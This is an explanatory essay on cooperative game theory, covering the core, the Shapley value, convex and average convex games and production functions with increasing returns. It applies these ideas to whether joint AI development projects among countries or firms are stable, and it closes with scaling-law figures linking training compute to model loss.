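# Economies of scale in AI development and whether joint AI projects form convex games

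## Coalitions, the core and Shapley's theorem on convex games

In a joint AI project, several developers or states pool computer chips, data and researchers to build one AI system. The economic case for such projects rests on economies of scale. If one large system is worth more than several small ones built with the same total resources, the parties gain by merging. They may still lack a reason to stay merged, because any subgroup could leave and build its own system. Cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve through binding agreements, gives conditions under which no subgroup gains by leaving. One of the best known is convexity, which means roughly that each newcomer adds more to a group the larger the group already is.

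The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* (2026) urged the European Union to start a club of "middle powers", including Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea, to share the costs of frontier AI development. The United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, and catching up is probably too expensive for any of these countries alone. *Digital swing states*, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, describes a three-country version in which India would bring talent, France low-carbon computing power and Japan precision hardware. But India and France could also go ahead without Japan, or Japan and France without India. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* (2026) describes two larger groups that already compete for the same countries, the US-led Pax Silica and the China-inspired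 World AI Cooperation Organisation.

### Worth, the core and the Shapley value

The theory starts from a set N of n parties. A coalition is any subset of N, and the grand coalition is N itself. Each coalition S has a worth v(S), which is the total value that S can secure and that its members can divide as they like. The empty coalition has worth zero. For an AI project, v(S) would be the value of the best system or systems that the members of S could build with their own resources, minus the cost.

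A game is superadditive if two separate coalitions are worth at least as much merged as apart:

v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S∪T), for all S and T with no member in common.

This requirement is fairly mild. A merged coalition can usually keep running the two projects separately, so merging does harm only if the merger itself adds costs.

A division x of the grand coalition's worth gives each party i an amount xᵢ. Write x(S) for the sum of the amounts that go to the members of S. The core is the set of divisions that satisfy

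x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

If x(S) were less than v(S), the members of S could leave, secure v(S) and all be better off. According to *Cooperative Games*, Serrano's (2007) survey of the field, the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed this idea in 1881 and Donald Gillies reinvented it for game theory in 1959.

In an illustrative example with three parties and values in billions of dollars, A has most of the chips, B has a large stock of data, and C has a strong group of researchers. Alone, A is worth 2, and B and C are worth 1 each. A and B together are worth 6, A and C 5, B and C 3, and all three 10. The game is superadditive. A division that gives A 3, B 2 and C 5 is not in the core, because A and B together receive 5 but could make 6 without C. A division that gives A 4, B 3 and C 3 is in the core, because A and B receive 7, A and C 7, and B and C 6, which is more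 than each pair could make without the third party, and no party gets less than it could make alone.

The core may contain many divisions or none. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, always selects exactly one. Let the parties join the project one at a time and pay each its marginal contribution, meaning the amount by which its arrival raises the worth of the coalition already there. Then average over all n! orders of joining. Party i receives

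φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S∪{i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i and |S| is the number of members of S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

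For the three parties the calculation looks like this:

| Order of joining | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

Shapley derived the formula from four requirements rather than from stability. The rule must distribute the whole worth, treat interchangeable parties alike, give nothing to a party that never adds anything, and be additive, so that the value of the sum of two games is the sum of their values. Only one rule satisfies all four. Additivity is the hardest to defend as a principle of fairness, and Manea (2017), in the lecture notes *Cooperative Games*, calls it mathematically convenient but difficult to motivate. It is still useful here, because if the worth of an AI project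 is a sum of parts, such as savings on chips and gains from shared data, the Shapley value of the whole is the sum of the Shapley values of the parts.

### Convexity

A game is convex, or supermodular, if for any two coalitions S and T, whether or not they overlap,

v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S∪T) + v(S∩T).

When S and T have no member in common, the last term is zero and the inequality reduces to superadditivity. Convexity is stronger because the inequality must also hold for coalitions that share members.

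An equivalent form is easier to read. A game is convex if and only if a party's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition it joins grows:

v(S∪{i}) − v(S) ≤ v(T∪{i}) − v(T), whenever S is part of T and i is in neither.

Oyama (2023), in *Cores of Convex Games*, lecture notes on Shapley's paper, proves the equivalence in a few lines. Applying the inequality on coalitions to S∪{i} and T, whose union is T∪{i} and whose intersection is S, and rearranging the terms gives the inequality on marginal contributions. For the converse, the proof takes the parties that are in S but not in T and adds them, one at a time, to both S∩T and T. Each party adds at least as much to the group that started from T, since that group always contains the other. Summing over all the steps gives v(S) − v(S∩T) ≤ v(S∪T) − v(T), which is the inequality on coalitions rearranged.

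*Core-based criterion for extreme supermodular functions* (2014) explains the name "convex game" by analogy with ordinary convex functions. The slope of a convex function never falls as its argument rises, and in a convex game a player's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition it joins grows.

In the example, A adds 2 to nobody, 5 to B, 4 to C and 7 to B and C together. B adds 1, then 4 to A or 2 to C, then 5 to both. C adds 1, then 3 to A or 2 to B, then 4 to both. No contribution falls as the coalition grows, so the game is convex. With three parties there is a shorter test, from Andreescu and Šunić (2007), in *Encouraging the grand coalition in convex cooperative games*. A superadditive game is convex exactly when, for each party i and the two others j and k,

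v(ij) + v(ik) ≤ v(N) + v(i).

For A, the inequality is 6 + 5 ≤ 10 + 2, which holds by only 1. If A and C together were worth 7 instead of 5, the game would still be superadditive but no longer convex.

### Shapley's theorem

The core of a convex game is never empty, and the Shapley value lies in it. Shapley established these results in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* (1965), a RAND Corporation memorandum, and *Cores of convex games* (1971).

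The proof starts with one order in which the parties join, numbered 1 to n. Each party receives its marginal contribution, which for party i is v({1,…,i}) − v({1,…,i−1}). Economists call this list of payments a marginal vector, and each row of the table above, except the average, is one. The payments in a marginal vector always add up to v(N), the worth of the grand coalition, because all the other terms cancel.

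Let S be any coalition that might leave. When each member of S joined the grand coalition, the earlier members of S were already present, possibly along with parties outside S. By convexity, the newcomer added at least as much to that group as it would have added to the earlier members of S alone. If S had formed alone in the same order, its members' contributions would have summed to v(S), so their actual payments sum to at least that much, and x(S) ≥ v(S). This holds for every S, so the marginal vector is in the core. In the order A, B, C, for instance, A and C receive 2 + 4 = 6, although they could make only 5 as a pair. The extra 1 arises because C adds 4 to A and B but would add only 3 to A alone.

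The argument works for every order, so in a convex game all the marginal vectors are in the core. The Shapley value is their average. Each condition that defines the core is a linear inequality (or, for the grand coalition, an equation), so if several divisions satisfy it, their average does too. The Shapley value is therefore also in the core. In the example, it gives A and B 7.5 together, compared with the 6 they could make without C. A and C get 7, compared with 5 without B, and B and C get 5.5, compared with 3 without A.

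Shapley also showed that the marginal vectors are exactly the corners of the core. With three parties the core is a polygon, and in the example it is a hexagon whose corners are the six rows of the table. Every marginal vector is a corner because it gives the first party in the order exactly its worth, the first two exactly theirs, and so on up to N. These are n independent equations, so only one division in the core satisfies them all. To show that every corner is a marginal vector, Oyama looks at the coalitions that receive exactly their worth at a given corner. If S and T are two of them, convexity implies that S∪T and S∩T are too. A longest chain of such coalitions runs from the empty coalition up to N. If one step of this chain added two or more parties, a little money could move between two of them in either direction without breaking the core's conditions, and the division would not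 be a corner. The chain therefore adds one party at a time, which gives an order of joining, and the corner is the marginal vector for that order.

*Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* (2026) notes that the corners of the core are not known for games in general. They are known for convex games, and they show how much each member's share can vary. A can receive anything from 2, its worth alone, to 7, the amount it adds when it joins the other two. B can receive from 1 to 5, and C from 1 to 4. Convexity therefore guarantees that a stable division exists but leaves a great deal to bargaining. The table also shows a drawback of paying each newcomer what it adds. A gets 2 if it joins first and 7 if it joins last, so it has a reason to wait. Averaging the payments over all joining orders removes that advantage.

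*Cores of Cooperative Games in Information Theory* (Madiman, 2008) sets out two further facts about convex games. Their cores are "large", meaning that any list of demands that gives every coalition at least its worth can be trimmed to a core division without raising anyone's demand, even if the demands add up to more than v(N). The theorem on marginal vectors also has a converse, named after Shapley and Ichiishi. The marginal vectors and their weighted averages make up the core only if the game is convex. So if a game is not convex, some order of joining produces payments that a subgroup could improve on by leaving.

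Another advantage of the Shapley value in convex games is that no party's payment falls when the coalition grows, as Andreescu and Šunić prove. If A and B worked without C and divided their 6 by the same rule, A would get 3.5 and B 2.5; with C, A gets 4.5 and B gets 3. A core division doesn't guarantee this. It ensures that no subgroup can gain as a whole by leaving, but a member of the subgroup might still prefer the smaller project under that project's division rule. Andreescu and Šunić remark that such a member could stay and work to undermine the larger project.

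Without convexity, the Shapley value can fall outside the core even when the core is not empty. Suppose A alone has the researchers, B and C each have enough chips for one project, and a second set of chips adds nothing. A with B, A with C, and all three together are then each worth 6, and every other coalition is worth zero. The only division in the core gives A everything, because A could avoid paying B by working with C, or avoid paying C by working with B. The Shapley value gives 4 to A and 1 each to B and C, so A and B together would receive 5 but could get 6 by leaving C out. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026), on paying creators whose work goes into AI-generated content, prefers a solution based on the core for this reason. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) also does not use Shapley's theorem for its coalitions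 of AI agents, because their game is submodular, meaning that marginal contributions shrink as a coalition grows.

### Why gains from merging do not suffice

If a game is superadditive, meaning that every merger creates value, two parties can always share that value in a way that keeps both in the coalition, but three parties may have no such division.

Suppose any two of three parties, A, B and C, have the resources for a competitive AI system worth 8, a party alone can build nothing of value, and all three together can build a slightly better system worth 10. Every merger adds value, including the last. A stable division must give each of the three pairs at least 8, or 24 in total. But each party belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' shares add up to only 20, and the core is empty. If the three agree on equal shares of 3.33, A and B can leave and take 4 each. C, left with nothing, can then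 offer A 5 and keep 3. B can respond by offering C 4 and keeping 4, and so on without end. Serrano discusses the best-known case, in which any two of three voters control a prize of fixed size, and interprets an empty core as a sign of strong instability.

The Bondareva–Shapley theorem gives the exact condition for a non-empty core. Olga Bondareva published it in 1963, and Shapley found it independently in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967). Each coalition S gets a weight λ(S) of zero or more, such that for every party the weights of the coalitions it belongs to add up to 1. The core is non-empty if and only if Σ λ(S)v(S) ≤ v(N) for all such weights. Manea interprets the weights as time. Each party has one unit of time to divide among coalitions, and a coalition that is active for half the time produces half its worth. The condition is then that no timetable produces more than the grand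 coalition does by working full-time.

For three parties in a superadditive game, only one timetable matters, in which each party spends half its time with each of the others. The condition becomes

v(AB) + v(AC) + v(BC) ≤ 2v(N).

A stable division can exist only if the worths of the three pairs sum to at most twice the worth of the grand coalition. In the game where each pair is worth 8, the grand coalition must therefore be worth at least 12 for a stable division to exist, and at least 16 for the game to be convex. If it is worth at least 12 but less than 16, the game has a nonempty core but is not convex.

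### What the model assumes

The definitions make three assumptions, each of which is open to doubt for AI projects. The first is that value is divisible. Serrano describes the model as one in which money transfers payoff between parties at a one-to-one rate. Revenue from a commercial AI model can be divided this way. Military advantage or control over how a system develops may not be, and a state that cares mostly about control might not accept cash instead.

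Cooperative game theory also assumes that agreements are binding, so a coalition that forms will carry out the division it has agreed. Companies can write contracts that courts enforce, but treaties between states are usually harder to enforce. A division in the core does not protect the other members if one takes its share and then stops contributing.

Finally, v(S) is a single number that does not depend on what the parties outside S do. Serrano states the assumption as outsiders being unable to prevent a coalition from securing its worth. For firms or states that compete over AI, this is the hardest of the three assumptions to justify, because a breakaway pair's system may be worth much less if everyone the pair left behind is building a larger one.

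## Which kinds of increasing returns make a game convex

Production has increasing returns to scale if multiplying all inputs by a factor multiplies output by more than that factor. Increasing returns to scale don't guarantee that a joint AI project is a convex game, because they describe what happens when all inputs grow in the same proportion. A party that joins a coalition brings its own mix of chips, data and researchers, and the coalition may already have plenty of what the newcomer offers.

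### One pooled input

The two conditions are closest when the parties pool a single input, such as compute. Let party i hold xᵢ units, let x(S) be the total coalition S holds, and let a project with x units be worth f(x), with f(0) = 0. Coalition S is then worth v(S) = f(x(S)). In *Cores of convex games*, Shapley studied games of this form in which f is convex, meaning its slope never falls.

If f is convex, a one-input game is convex for every distribution of the input. A party with h units adds f(t + h) − f(t) to a coalition that holds t units, and for a convex f this difference never falls as t grows. Conversely, if f is continuous and the game is convex for every distribution, then f is convex. A continuous function that is not convex has some t and h for which the first h units on top of t add more than the next h units. If three parties hold t, h and h units, the third then adds less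 to the other two together than to the first alone, so the game is not convex. A fixed cost does not prevent convexity, because a function that stays at zero up to some outlay and then rises in a straight line is convex.

Increasing returns ask for less. With one input, they mean only that the average f(x)/x rises with x. The average can keep rising after the slope has started to fall, as long as the slope is still above the average. Suppose three parties have one unit each, one unit is worth nothing, and two units are worth 1. The second party to join adds 1, and the average at two units is 0.5. What happens next depends on f(3):

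| f(3) | The third party adds | Average at three units | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 | The game is convex |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Not convex, but equal shares are in the core |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | The core is empty |

In the last row, average value per unit peaks at two units, before everyone has joined. The three pairs are worth 3 in total, more than twice the grand coalition's 1.2, so no division is stable even though every merger creates value. For equal parties, the core is non-empty exactly when the grand coalition's value per unit is at least as high as any smaller coalition's. In this example, f(3) would have to be at least 1.5.

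Leng, Luo and Liang (2020) studied games like the one in the last row, where a party adds less to any non-empty coalition as that coalition grows. The core of such a game is non-empty only if a separate condition holds, and even then the Shapley value may lie outside it. The core has at most as many corners as there are parties, fewer than the core of a convex game can have.

Josep Izquierdo and Carles Rafels gave the case of a rising average a general form in 2001, which they called an average monotonic game. As Giménez-Gómez, Sudhölter and Vilella (2023), in *Average monotonic cooperative games with nontransferable utility*, restate the definition, no coalition's worth is negative, and each party has a weight αᵢ of zero or more such that v(S)/α(S) never falls as the coalition grows. With one pooled input and a rising average, the weights can simply be the contributions. The natural division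 then pays each party in proportion to its weight,

pᵢ = αᵢ · v(N)/α(N),

and this division is always in the core. Coalition S receives α(S) times the average of the grand coalition. That average is at least v(S)/α(S), so S receives at least v(S).

Giménez-Gómez and colleagues also show that no member's payment falls when the coalition grows, if smaller coalitions use the same rule. They extend both results to games in which the parties cannot transfer value to each other, as may be the case with military advantage.

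*The proportional distribution in a cooperative model with external opportunities* (Di Luca, Izquierdo and Rafels) gives an example with three investors who put in 100, 100 and 300. Investments below 500 return 20%, and investments of 500 or more return 30%. Together the investors earn 150, and the proportional division gives them 30, 30 and 90. This game is convex because only the full group reaches the threshold. But the return function is not convex, since it jumps at 500 and then rises steadily. If a fourth investor with 200 joins, the game stops being convex. The first investor adds 70 to what the second and third earn, by bringing them to the threshold, but adds only 30 when the fourth is also in the group, because the other three have already passed it. The proportional division is still in the core.

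Di Luca and colleagues instead use the fourth investor as an outside option. The investor with 300 could reach 500 with the outsider alone, without the two small partners, who have no such alternative. They apply a solution called the bargaining set, which keeps only the divisions where every member's objection against another has an answer. The only division left gives the small partners 20 each, the amount each could earn alone, and the large partner 110. The largest member of a joint AI project could similarly object to a proportional split if it had another potential partner.

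Unlike the proportional division, the Shapley value can fall outside the core. Suppose A has 8 units of compute and B and C have 1 each. A project with fewer than 9 units is worth nothing, and a project with 9 or more is worth 1 per unit. A can then make 9 with either B or C, and all three can make 10 together. The proportional division of 8, 1 and 1 is in the core. The Shapley value gives A 6.33 and B and C 1.83 each, so A and B together receive 8.17, although they could make 9 without C.

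### Several inputs

AI projects combine several inputs, and Shapley remarked in a note to his 1971 paper that a convex production function may then produce a game that is not even superadditive. As an artificial example, suppose a coalition's worth is the square of the difference between its compute and its talent, which is a convex function. A party with one unit of compute and a party with one unit of talent are each worth 1 alone, but together they are worth nothing. Convexity restricts how worth changes along every straight line, including lines that trade one input for another, but it does not require the inputs to be complements.

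A game can also fail to be convex even if more of one input never lowers the marginal return to the others. *A Note on Shapley's Convex Measure Games* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Rafels, 2002) gives the example f(x, y) = −x² − y², where one party holds 2 and 1 units of the two inputs and the other holds 1 and 2. Each party alone is worth −5, but together they are worth −18, less than their separate total of −10. The inputs don't affect each other's returns, but the marginal return to each falls as more of it is used.

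The condition that does work combines both requirements. A function is ultramodular if more of any input never lowers the marginal return to any input, itself included. Marinacci and Montrucchio (2003), in *Ultramodular functions*, treat the class as a generalisation of convexity for functions of one variable. *Monotonic Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods* (2022) includes a proof that the whole list of marginal returns never falls as inputs rise, even at the boundary where some inputs are zero. That boundary matters for a coalition with, say, chips but no researchers. For smooth functions the test is that all second derivatives are zero or positive:

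∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ≥ 0, for all inputs i and j, including i = j.

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Rafels use an equivalent condition, which they call directional convexity. It requires that f(x) + f(y) ≤ f(z) + f(t) for any four bundles of inputs x, y, z and t with x + y = z + t, where z has no more of any input than x or y, and t has no less. The convexity of the game follows in one step. Let x and y be the inputs of coalitions S and T, z those of S∩T, and t those of S∪T. Then x + y = z + t, because players in both S and T are counted twice on each side, and the inequality on f becomes the one that defines a convex game.

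Martínez-de-Albéniz and Rafels also prove a converse, that every convex game can be generated by an ultramodular function with at most as many inputs as there are parties. Their construction treats each party's participation as a separate input. *Basic facts concerning supermodular functions* (2016) allows pooled inputs to exceed the sum of what the members bring. An ultramodular production function still gives a convex game if each input is itself a convex game and output never falls as inputs rise.

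*Cooperative product games* (Dehez 2023) describes a production game with increasing returns that meets the condition. Each party has a factor of 1 or more, and a coalition is worth the product of its members' factors minus 1. With factors of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5, the parties are worth 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 alone and 1.52 together. Adding members never lowers the product that a newcomer multiplies, so the newcomer's contribution never falls as the coalition grows. A joint AI project would resemble this game if each member supplied a different input that made all the other inputs more productive.

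Members may also supply the same ingredient. The usual model is the Cobb–Douglas function C^a · T^b, where C is compute and T is research talent. The exponents are elasticities, so a 1% rise in compute raises output by about a%. Multiplying both inputs by λ multiplies output by λ^(a+b), so returns to scale are increasing if a + b is more than 1. The second derivative with respect to compute is a(a − 1)C^(a−2)T^b, which is negative whenever a is between 0 and 1, however large b is. The function is therefore ultramodular only if both exponents are at least 1, in which case doubling both inputs at least quadruples output, whereas increasing returns require only that output more than doubles.

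Failing the test means that some distribution of the inputs gives a game that is not convex, but when a + b is at least 1, this can happen only if parties hold compute and talent in different proportions. If the proportions are the same, a coalition's inputs are a single bundle scaled up or down, and the problem reduces to one input with f(x) = x^(a+b), which is convex. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.8, for example, three developers who each have one unit of each input add 1, 1.83 and 2.37 as they join.

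### Compute in two hands, talent in one

In the simplest case of this kind, A and B have one unit of compute each and no talent, and D has one unit of talent and no compute. No party can build anything alone, and neither can A and B as a pair. The other coalitions are worth

v(AD) = v(BD) = 1, v(ABD) = 2^a.

The exponent on talent does not appear, because any coalition that can build anything has all the talent. It still affects returns to scale. With b = 0.8, the exponents sum to 1.5 when a = 0.7 and to 1.1 when a = 0.3, so returns are increasing in both cases.

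By the three-party test, the game is convex only if v(AD) + v(BD) ≤ v(ABD) + v(D), which here means 2 ≤ 2^a. This fails for every a below 1. A adds 1 when it joins D alone, but only 2^a − 1 when it joins B and D, which is 0.62 at a = 0.7 and 0.23 at a = 0.3. A and B are substitutes, so whichever joins D first adds most of the gains from compute.

The core is never empty, because it always includes the division that gives D everything. A can receive at most 2^a − 1, since otherwise B and D would be left with less than 1, and the same limit applies to B. Any division that gives A and B each between zero and that limit, and the rest to D, is stable. The game is average monotonic for every positive a if D has all the weight, but the resulting proportional division gives A and B nothing.

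Even in the core division least favourable to it, D receives 2 − 2^a, which is 0.38 at a = 0.7 and 0.77 at a = 0.3. In a convex game, no party is guaranteed more than it can make alone. *Core-based criterion for extreme supermodular functions* restates the general property, called exactness, that for every coalition the core of a convex game includes a division giving that coalition exactly its worth. Here D is worth nothing alone but can make A and B compete for it, and its guaranteed minimum is higher the faster the returns to compute diminish.

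The Shapley value gives A and B 2^a/3 − 1/6 each and D 2^a/3 + 1/3. A and D together get 2^(a+1)/3 + 1/6, which is at least 1 only if 2^a ≥ 1.25, meaning a is at least about 0.32. At a = 0.7 the Shapley value is well inside the core. At a = 0.3, A and D together get 0.987 but could get 1 by leaving B out. Increasing returns alone therefore do not make the Shapley value stable, though the incentive to leave is small in this case.

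### A division that works under increasing returns

The example suggests looking for a division that stays in the core for any distribution of the inputs, as the proportional one does with a single input. One exists under fairly general conditions. Let F be the production function, and suppose that output never falls as inputs rise, that F is smooth at the combined inputs X of all the parties, and that F(X) is positive. Two further properties are needed:

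- F is homogeneous of degree k, with k at least 1. Multiplying all inputs by λ multiplies output by λ^k, so returns to scale are constant or increasing.
- F is quasi-concave. If two bundles of inputs give the same output, any mix of the two gives at least as much.

Now pay each party the marginal product of its inputs, meaning the extra output from one more unit of each input it brings, times the number of units, and divide by k. If xᵢ is party i's bundle and ∇F(X) is the list of marginal products at X, party i receives

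∇F(X) · xᵢ / k.

By Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, ∇F(X) · X = kF(X), so paying full marginal products would distribute k times what the project is worth. Dividing by k makes the payments add up to F(X).

To see that no coalition gains by leaving, take a coalition S with inputs y, and let s be the share of F(X) that it receives. Define G = F^(1/k), which is homogeneous of degree 1. A non-negative function that is quasi-concave and homogeneous of degree 1 is also concave, so its graph lies below its tangent at X, and G(y) ≤ ∇G(X) · y. The right-hand side equals s · G(X). Raising both sides to the power k gives

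F(y) ≤ s^k · F(X) ≤ s · F(X).

The last step holds because s is between 0 and 1 and k is at least 1. The coalition's own project is worth at most what the coalition already receives, so the division is in the core.

The proof also shows that a coalition loses more by breaking away when increasing returns are stronger. A coalition that receives half the total can make at most 35% of the total on its own if k is 1.5, and at most 47% if k is 1.1.

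The Cobb–Douglas function is quasi-concave for all positive exponents. Under this rule the owners of compute share a/(a + b) of the total in proportion to their holdings, and the owners of talent share b/(a + b) in the same way. For A, B and D the two divisions compare as follows:

| | a = 0.7, b = 0.8 | a = 0.3, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of all three | 1.625 | 1.231 |
| Most that A can receive in the core | 0.625 | 0.231 |
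| Shapley value: A and B each | 0.375 | 0.244 |
| Shapley value: D | 0.875 | 0.744 |
| Marginal products divided by k: A and B each | 0.379 | 0.168 |
| Marginal products divided by k: D | 0.866 | 0.895 |

At a = 0.7 the Shapley value and the marginal-product rule give almost the same payments. At a = 0.3 the Shapley value pays A slightly more than the core allows, while the marginal-product rule pays A less and gives A and D a combined 1.063. The Shapley value includes the orders in which A meets D before B does, when a unit of compute is worth a lot. The marginal-product rule values every unit of compute as if it were the last one added, then scales the payments so that they add up to the total.

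In a closely related result, Spulber (1986) showed in *Value Allocation with Economies of Scale* that the Aumann–Shapley value is in the core of a benefit-sharing game with non-decreasing returns to scale. This value prices each input at its average marginal product as the whole project grows from nothing to full size with its inputs in fixed proportions. For a homogeneous function of degree k, the marginal products at a fraction t of full size are t^(k−1) times those at full size. The average of t^(k−1) over t from 0 to 1 is 1/k, so the Aumann–Shapley value pays each input 1/k of its marginal product at full size, as the rule above does.

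Economists had earlier looked for a core under increasing returns in models of whole economies, where people have preferences over goods as well as claims on money. Sharkey (1979), in *Existence of a Core When There Are Increasing Returns*, considered a game without side payments. The game has a core if the cost function is subhomogeneous and quasi-convex and preferences meet conditions that Sharkey calls "restrictive but plausible". Subhomogeneity means that scaling up production does not raise cost per unit, and quasi-convexity means that a mix of two output bundles costs no more than the more expensive bundle. These properties play similar roles to k ≥ 1 and quasi-concavity in the proof above. Quinzii (1982), in *An existence theorem for the core of a productive economy*, gave a theorem for economies with increasing returns that make one output from several inputs, which is closer to the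 case of an AI project.

Böhm (1988), in *Returns to size vs returns to scale*, objected to the emphasis on returns to scale in this literature. Under otherwise standard assumptions, a balancedness condition on what coalitions can produce guarantees a core, and this condition neither requires nor implies anything about returns to scale. The assumption Herbert Scarf used to obtain a core with increasing returns works because it implies balancedness.

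Two small cases support Böhm's point. Suppose first that a project needs any two of chips, data and researchers, and its worth is the largest of three products: chips times data, chips times researchers, or data times researchers. Doubling all the inputs quadruples worth, so returns to scale are strongly increasing. If each of three parties has one unit of a different input, every pair is worth 1 and so are all three together, so the core is empty. The function is not quasi-concave, because each pair's bundle gives 1 but the average of the three bundles, two thirds of a unit of each input, gives only 4/9. The second case uses A, B and D with a = 0.3 and lowers the exponent on talent from 0.8 to 0.5. The exponents now sum to 0.8, so returns to scale are decreasing, but every coalition's worth is unchanged and so is the core.

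### When the Shapley value is stable without convexity

Parties may still prefer the Shapley value to a division based on marginal products, for instance because they can calculate it from the worths of coalitions without agreeing on a production function. Elena Iñarra and José Usategui looked for a weaker condition than convexity that keeps it in the core, and proposed average convexity in *The Shapley value and average convex games* (1993). In an average convex game, only the sum of the contributions of the smaller coalition's members must never fall as the coalition grows:

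Σ [v(S) − v(S\{i})] ≤ Σ [v(T) − v(T\{i})], whenever S is part of T,

where both sums run over the members i of S, and S\{i} means S without i. One member's contribution may fall if the contributions of others rise enough to make up for it. Skoda and Venel (2023), in *Weighted average-convexity and Shapley values*, note that Yves Sprumont had found the same result independently in 1990. Average convexity also implies superadditivity and guarantees that some scheme of divisions exists in which no member loses when the coalition grows.

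The game of A, B and D is average convex if A's and D's contributions to the grand coalition add up to at least as much as their contributions to the pair A and D. Each contributes 1 to the pair, for a sum of 2. In the grand coalition, A contributes 2^a − 1 and D contributes 2^a, so the game is average convex if 2^a is at least 1.5, or a is at least about 0.58. For a between 0.32 and 0.58, the Shapley value is in the core although the game is not average convex, so average convexity is sufficient but not necessary for the Shapley value to be in the core.

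*The Shapley value and average convex games* includes a Cobb–Douglas example in which all parties have the same amount of capital but may have different amounts of labour. The game is average convex if the exponent on capital is at most 1 and the exponent on labour is at least 1. If we replace capital with compute and labour with talent, the example describes an AI project whose members contribute equal compute but very different research teams.

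It matters whether D holds as much compute as A and B. Suppose D has one unit of its own, as they do, besides all the talent. With a = 0.3, D is now worth 1 alone, 1.23 with either partner and 1.39 with both. The game is still not convex, because the second partner adds less than the first. But the Shapley value gives A and B 0.09 each and D 1.21, so A and D together receive 1.30, more than the 1.23 they could make without B. D now depends less on A and B than it did when it had no compute. It then needed one of them to build anything, so the first unit of compute was worth far more than the second.

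The Shapley value treats every order of joining as equally likely, which the parties may reject if, say, one of them represents many countries. Weighted versions of the Shapley value can account for such differences. In a convex game, all of these versions are in the core, but average convexity guarantees this only for equal weights. Skoda and Venel therefore define a separate condition for each system of weights, and show that a game meets all of these conditions only if it is convex. If a project's members are expected to argue about weights, convexity gives them more assurance than average convexity that the resulting division will be in the core.

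For three parties, Dehez and Pacini (2024), in *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core*, reduce the matter to three inequalities. Subtract from each coalition's worth what its members could make alone, and rescale so that the total gain from cooperation is 1. Let p ≤ q ≤ r be the gains that the three pairs can secure. For a superadditive game,

- the core is non-empty if and only if p + q + r ≤ 2,
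- the Shapley value is in the core if and only if r ≤ 1 − (p + q)/4,
- the game is convex if and only if q + r ≤ 1.

In a three-party game, if the pair with the most to gain has no reason to leave under the Shapley value, no other pair has a reason to leave either. When the core is non-empty, the Shapley value is in it if no pair can secure more than two thirds of the total gain. In one example, the parties are worth 25, 15 and 20 alone. The first and second are worth 40 together, the first and third 69, and the second and third 66. The game is superadditive with a non-empty core once all three together are worth at least 91. The Shapley value is in the core from 97, but the game is convex only from 115.

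Dehez and Pacini calculate how common each case is, treating all combinations of p, q and r as equally likely. Among three-party superadditive games with a non-empty core, 64% have the Shapley value in the core and 30% are convex. Convexity is therefore a much stronger condition than having a stable Shapley value. The 64% is not the probability that a given AI project is stable, because the worths in such a project depend on who owns what rather than on random draws. The figure also doesn't apply to projects with more members, which have many more coalitions that could object.

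### The conditions compared

The table lists the conditions roughly from strongest to weakest, but those in the middle do not form a strict ranking. The game with four investors is average monotonic but not average convex. Conversely, if A makes 1 alone, B and C make 1 as a pair, and joining the two projects adds nothing, the game is convex, but no choice of weights makes it average monotonic. The last column applies each condition to A, B and D when the exponents are positive and D has all the talent and no compute.

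| Condition | What it guarantees | When it holds for A, B and D |
|---|---|---|
| Ultramodular production function | A convex game for every distribution of the inputs | a and b both at least 1 |
| Convex game | Every marginal vector and the Shapley value are in the core, as are all weighted Shapley values | a at least 1 |
| Average convex game | The Shapley value is in the core | a at least 0.58 |
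| Average monotonic game | Division in proportion to the weights is in the core; the Shapley value may not be | Always, with all the weight on D |
| Quasi-concave output, homogeneous of degree k ≥ 1 | Marginal products divided by k are in the core for every distribution of the inputs; the Shapley value may not be | a + b at least 1 |
| Balanced game | Some division is in the core | Always |
| Superadditive game | No merger loses value; with three or more parties the core may be empty | Always |

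## Compute: what pooled chips buy and what linking them costs

When parties pool a single input, the game is convex for every distribution of that input if and only if worth is a convex function of the total. Worth depends on compute in two steps. More compute makes a system more capable, and a more capable system is worth more. Researchers have measured the first step in detail but know much less about the second.

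### From compute to loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts on average, so lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as training compute and data grow. When developers divide their compute between model size and data in the best proportion, the law takes the form

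L(C) = E + A · C^(−α),

where C is training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, A · C^(−α), is the reducible loss. The best-known fit comes from DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a version with E = 1.7, A = 1070 and α = 0.155. By this formula, doubling compute from 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP lowers the loss from 1.843 to 1.828.

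Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, or about 90 times at the Chinchilla exponent of α = 0.154. The exponent varies with the data and how a model splits text into tokens. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured 0.093 in small experiments, and at that exponent the same halving would take about 1,700 times as much compute.

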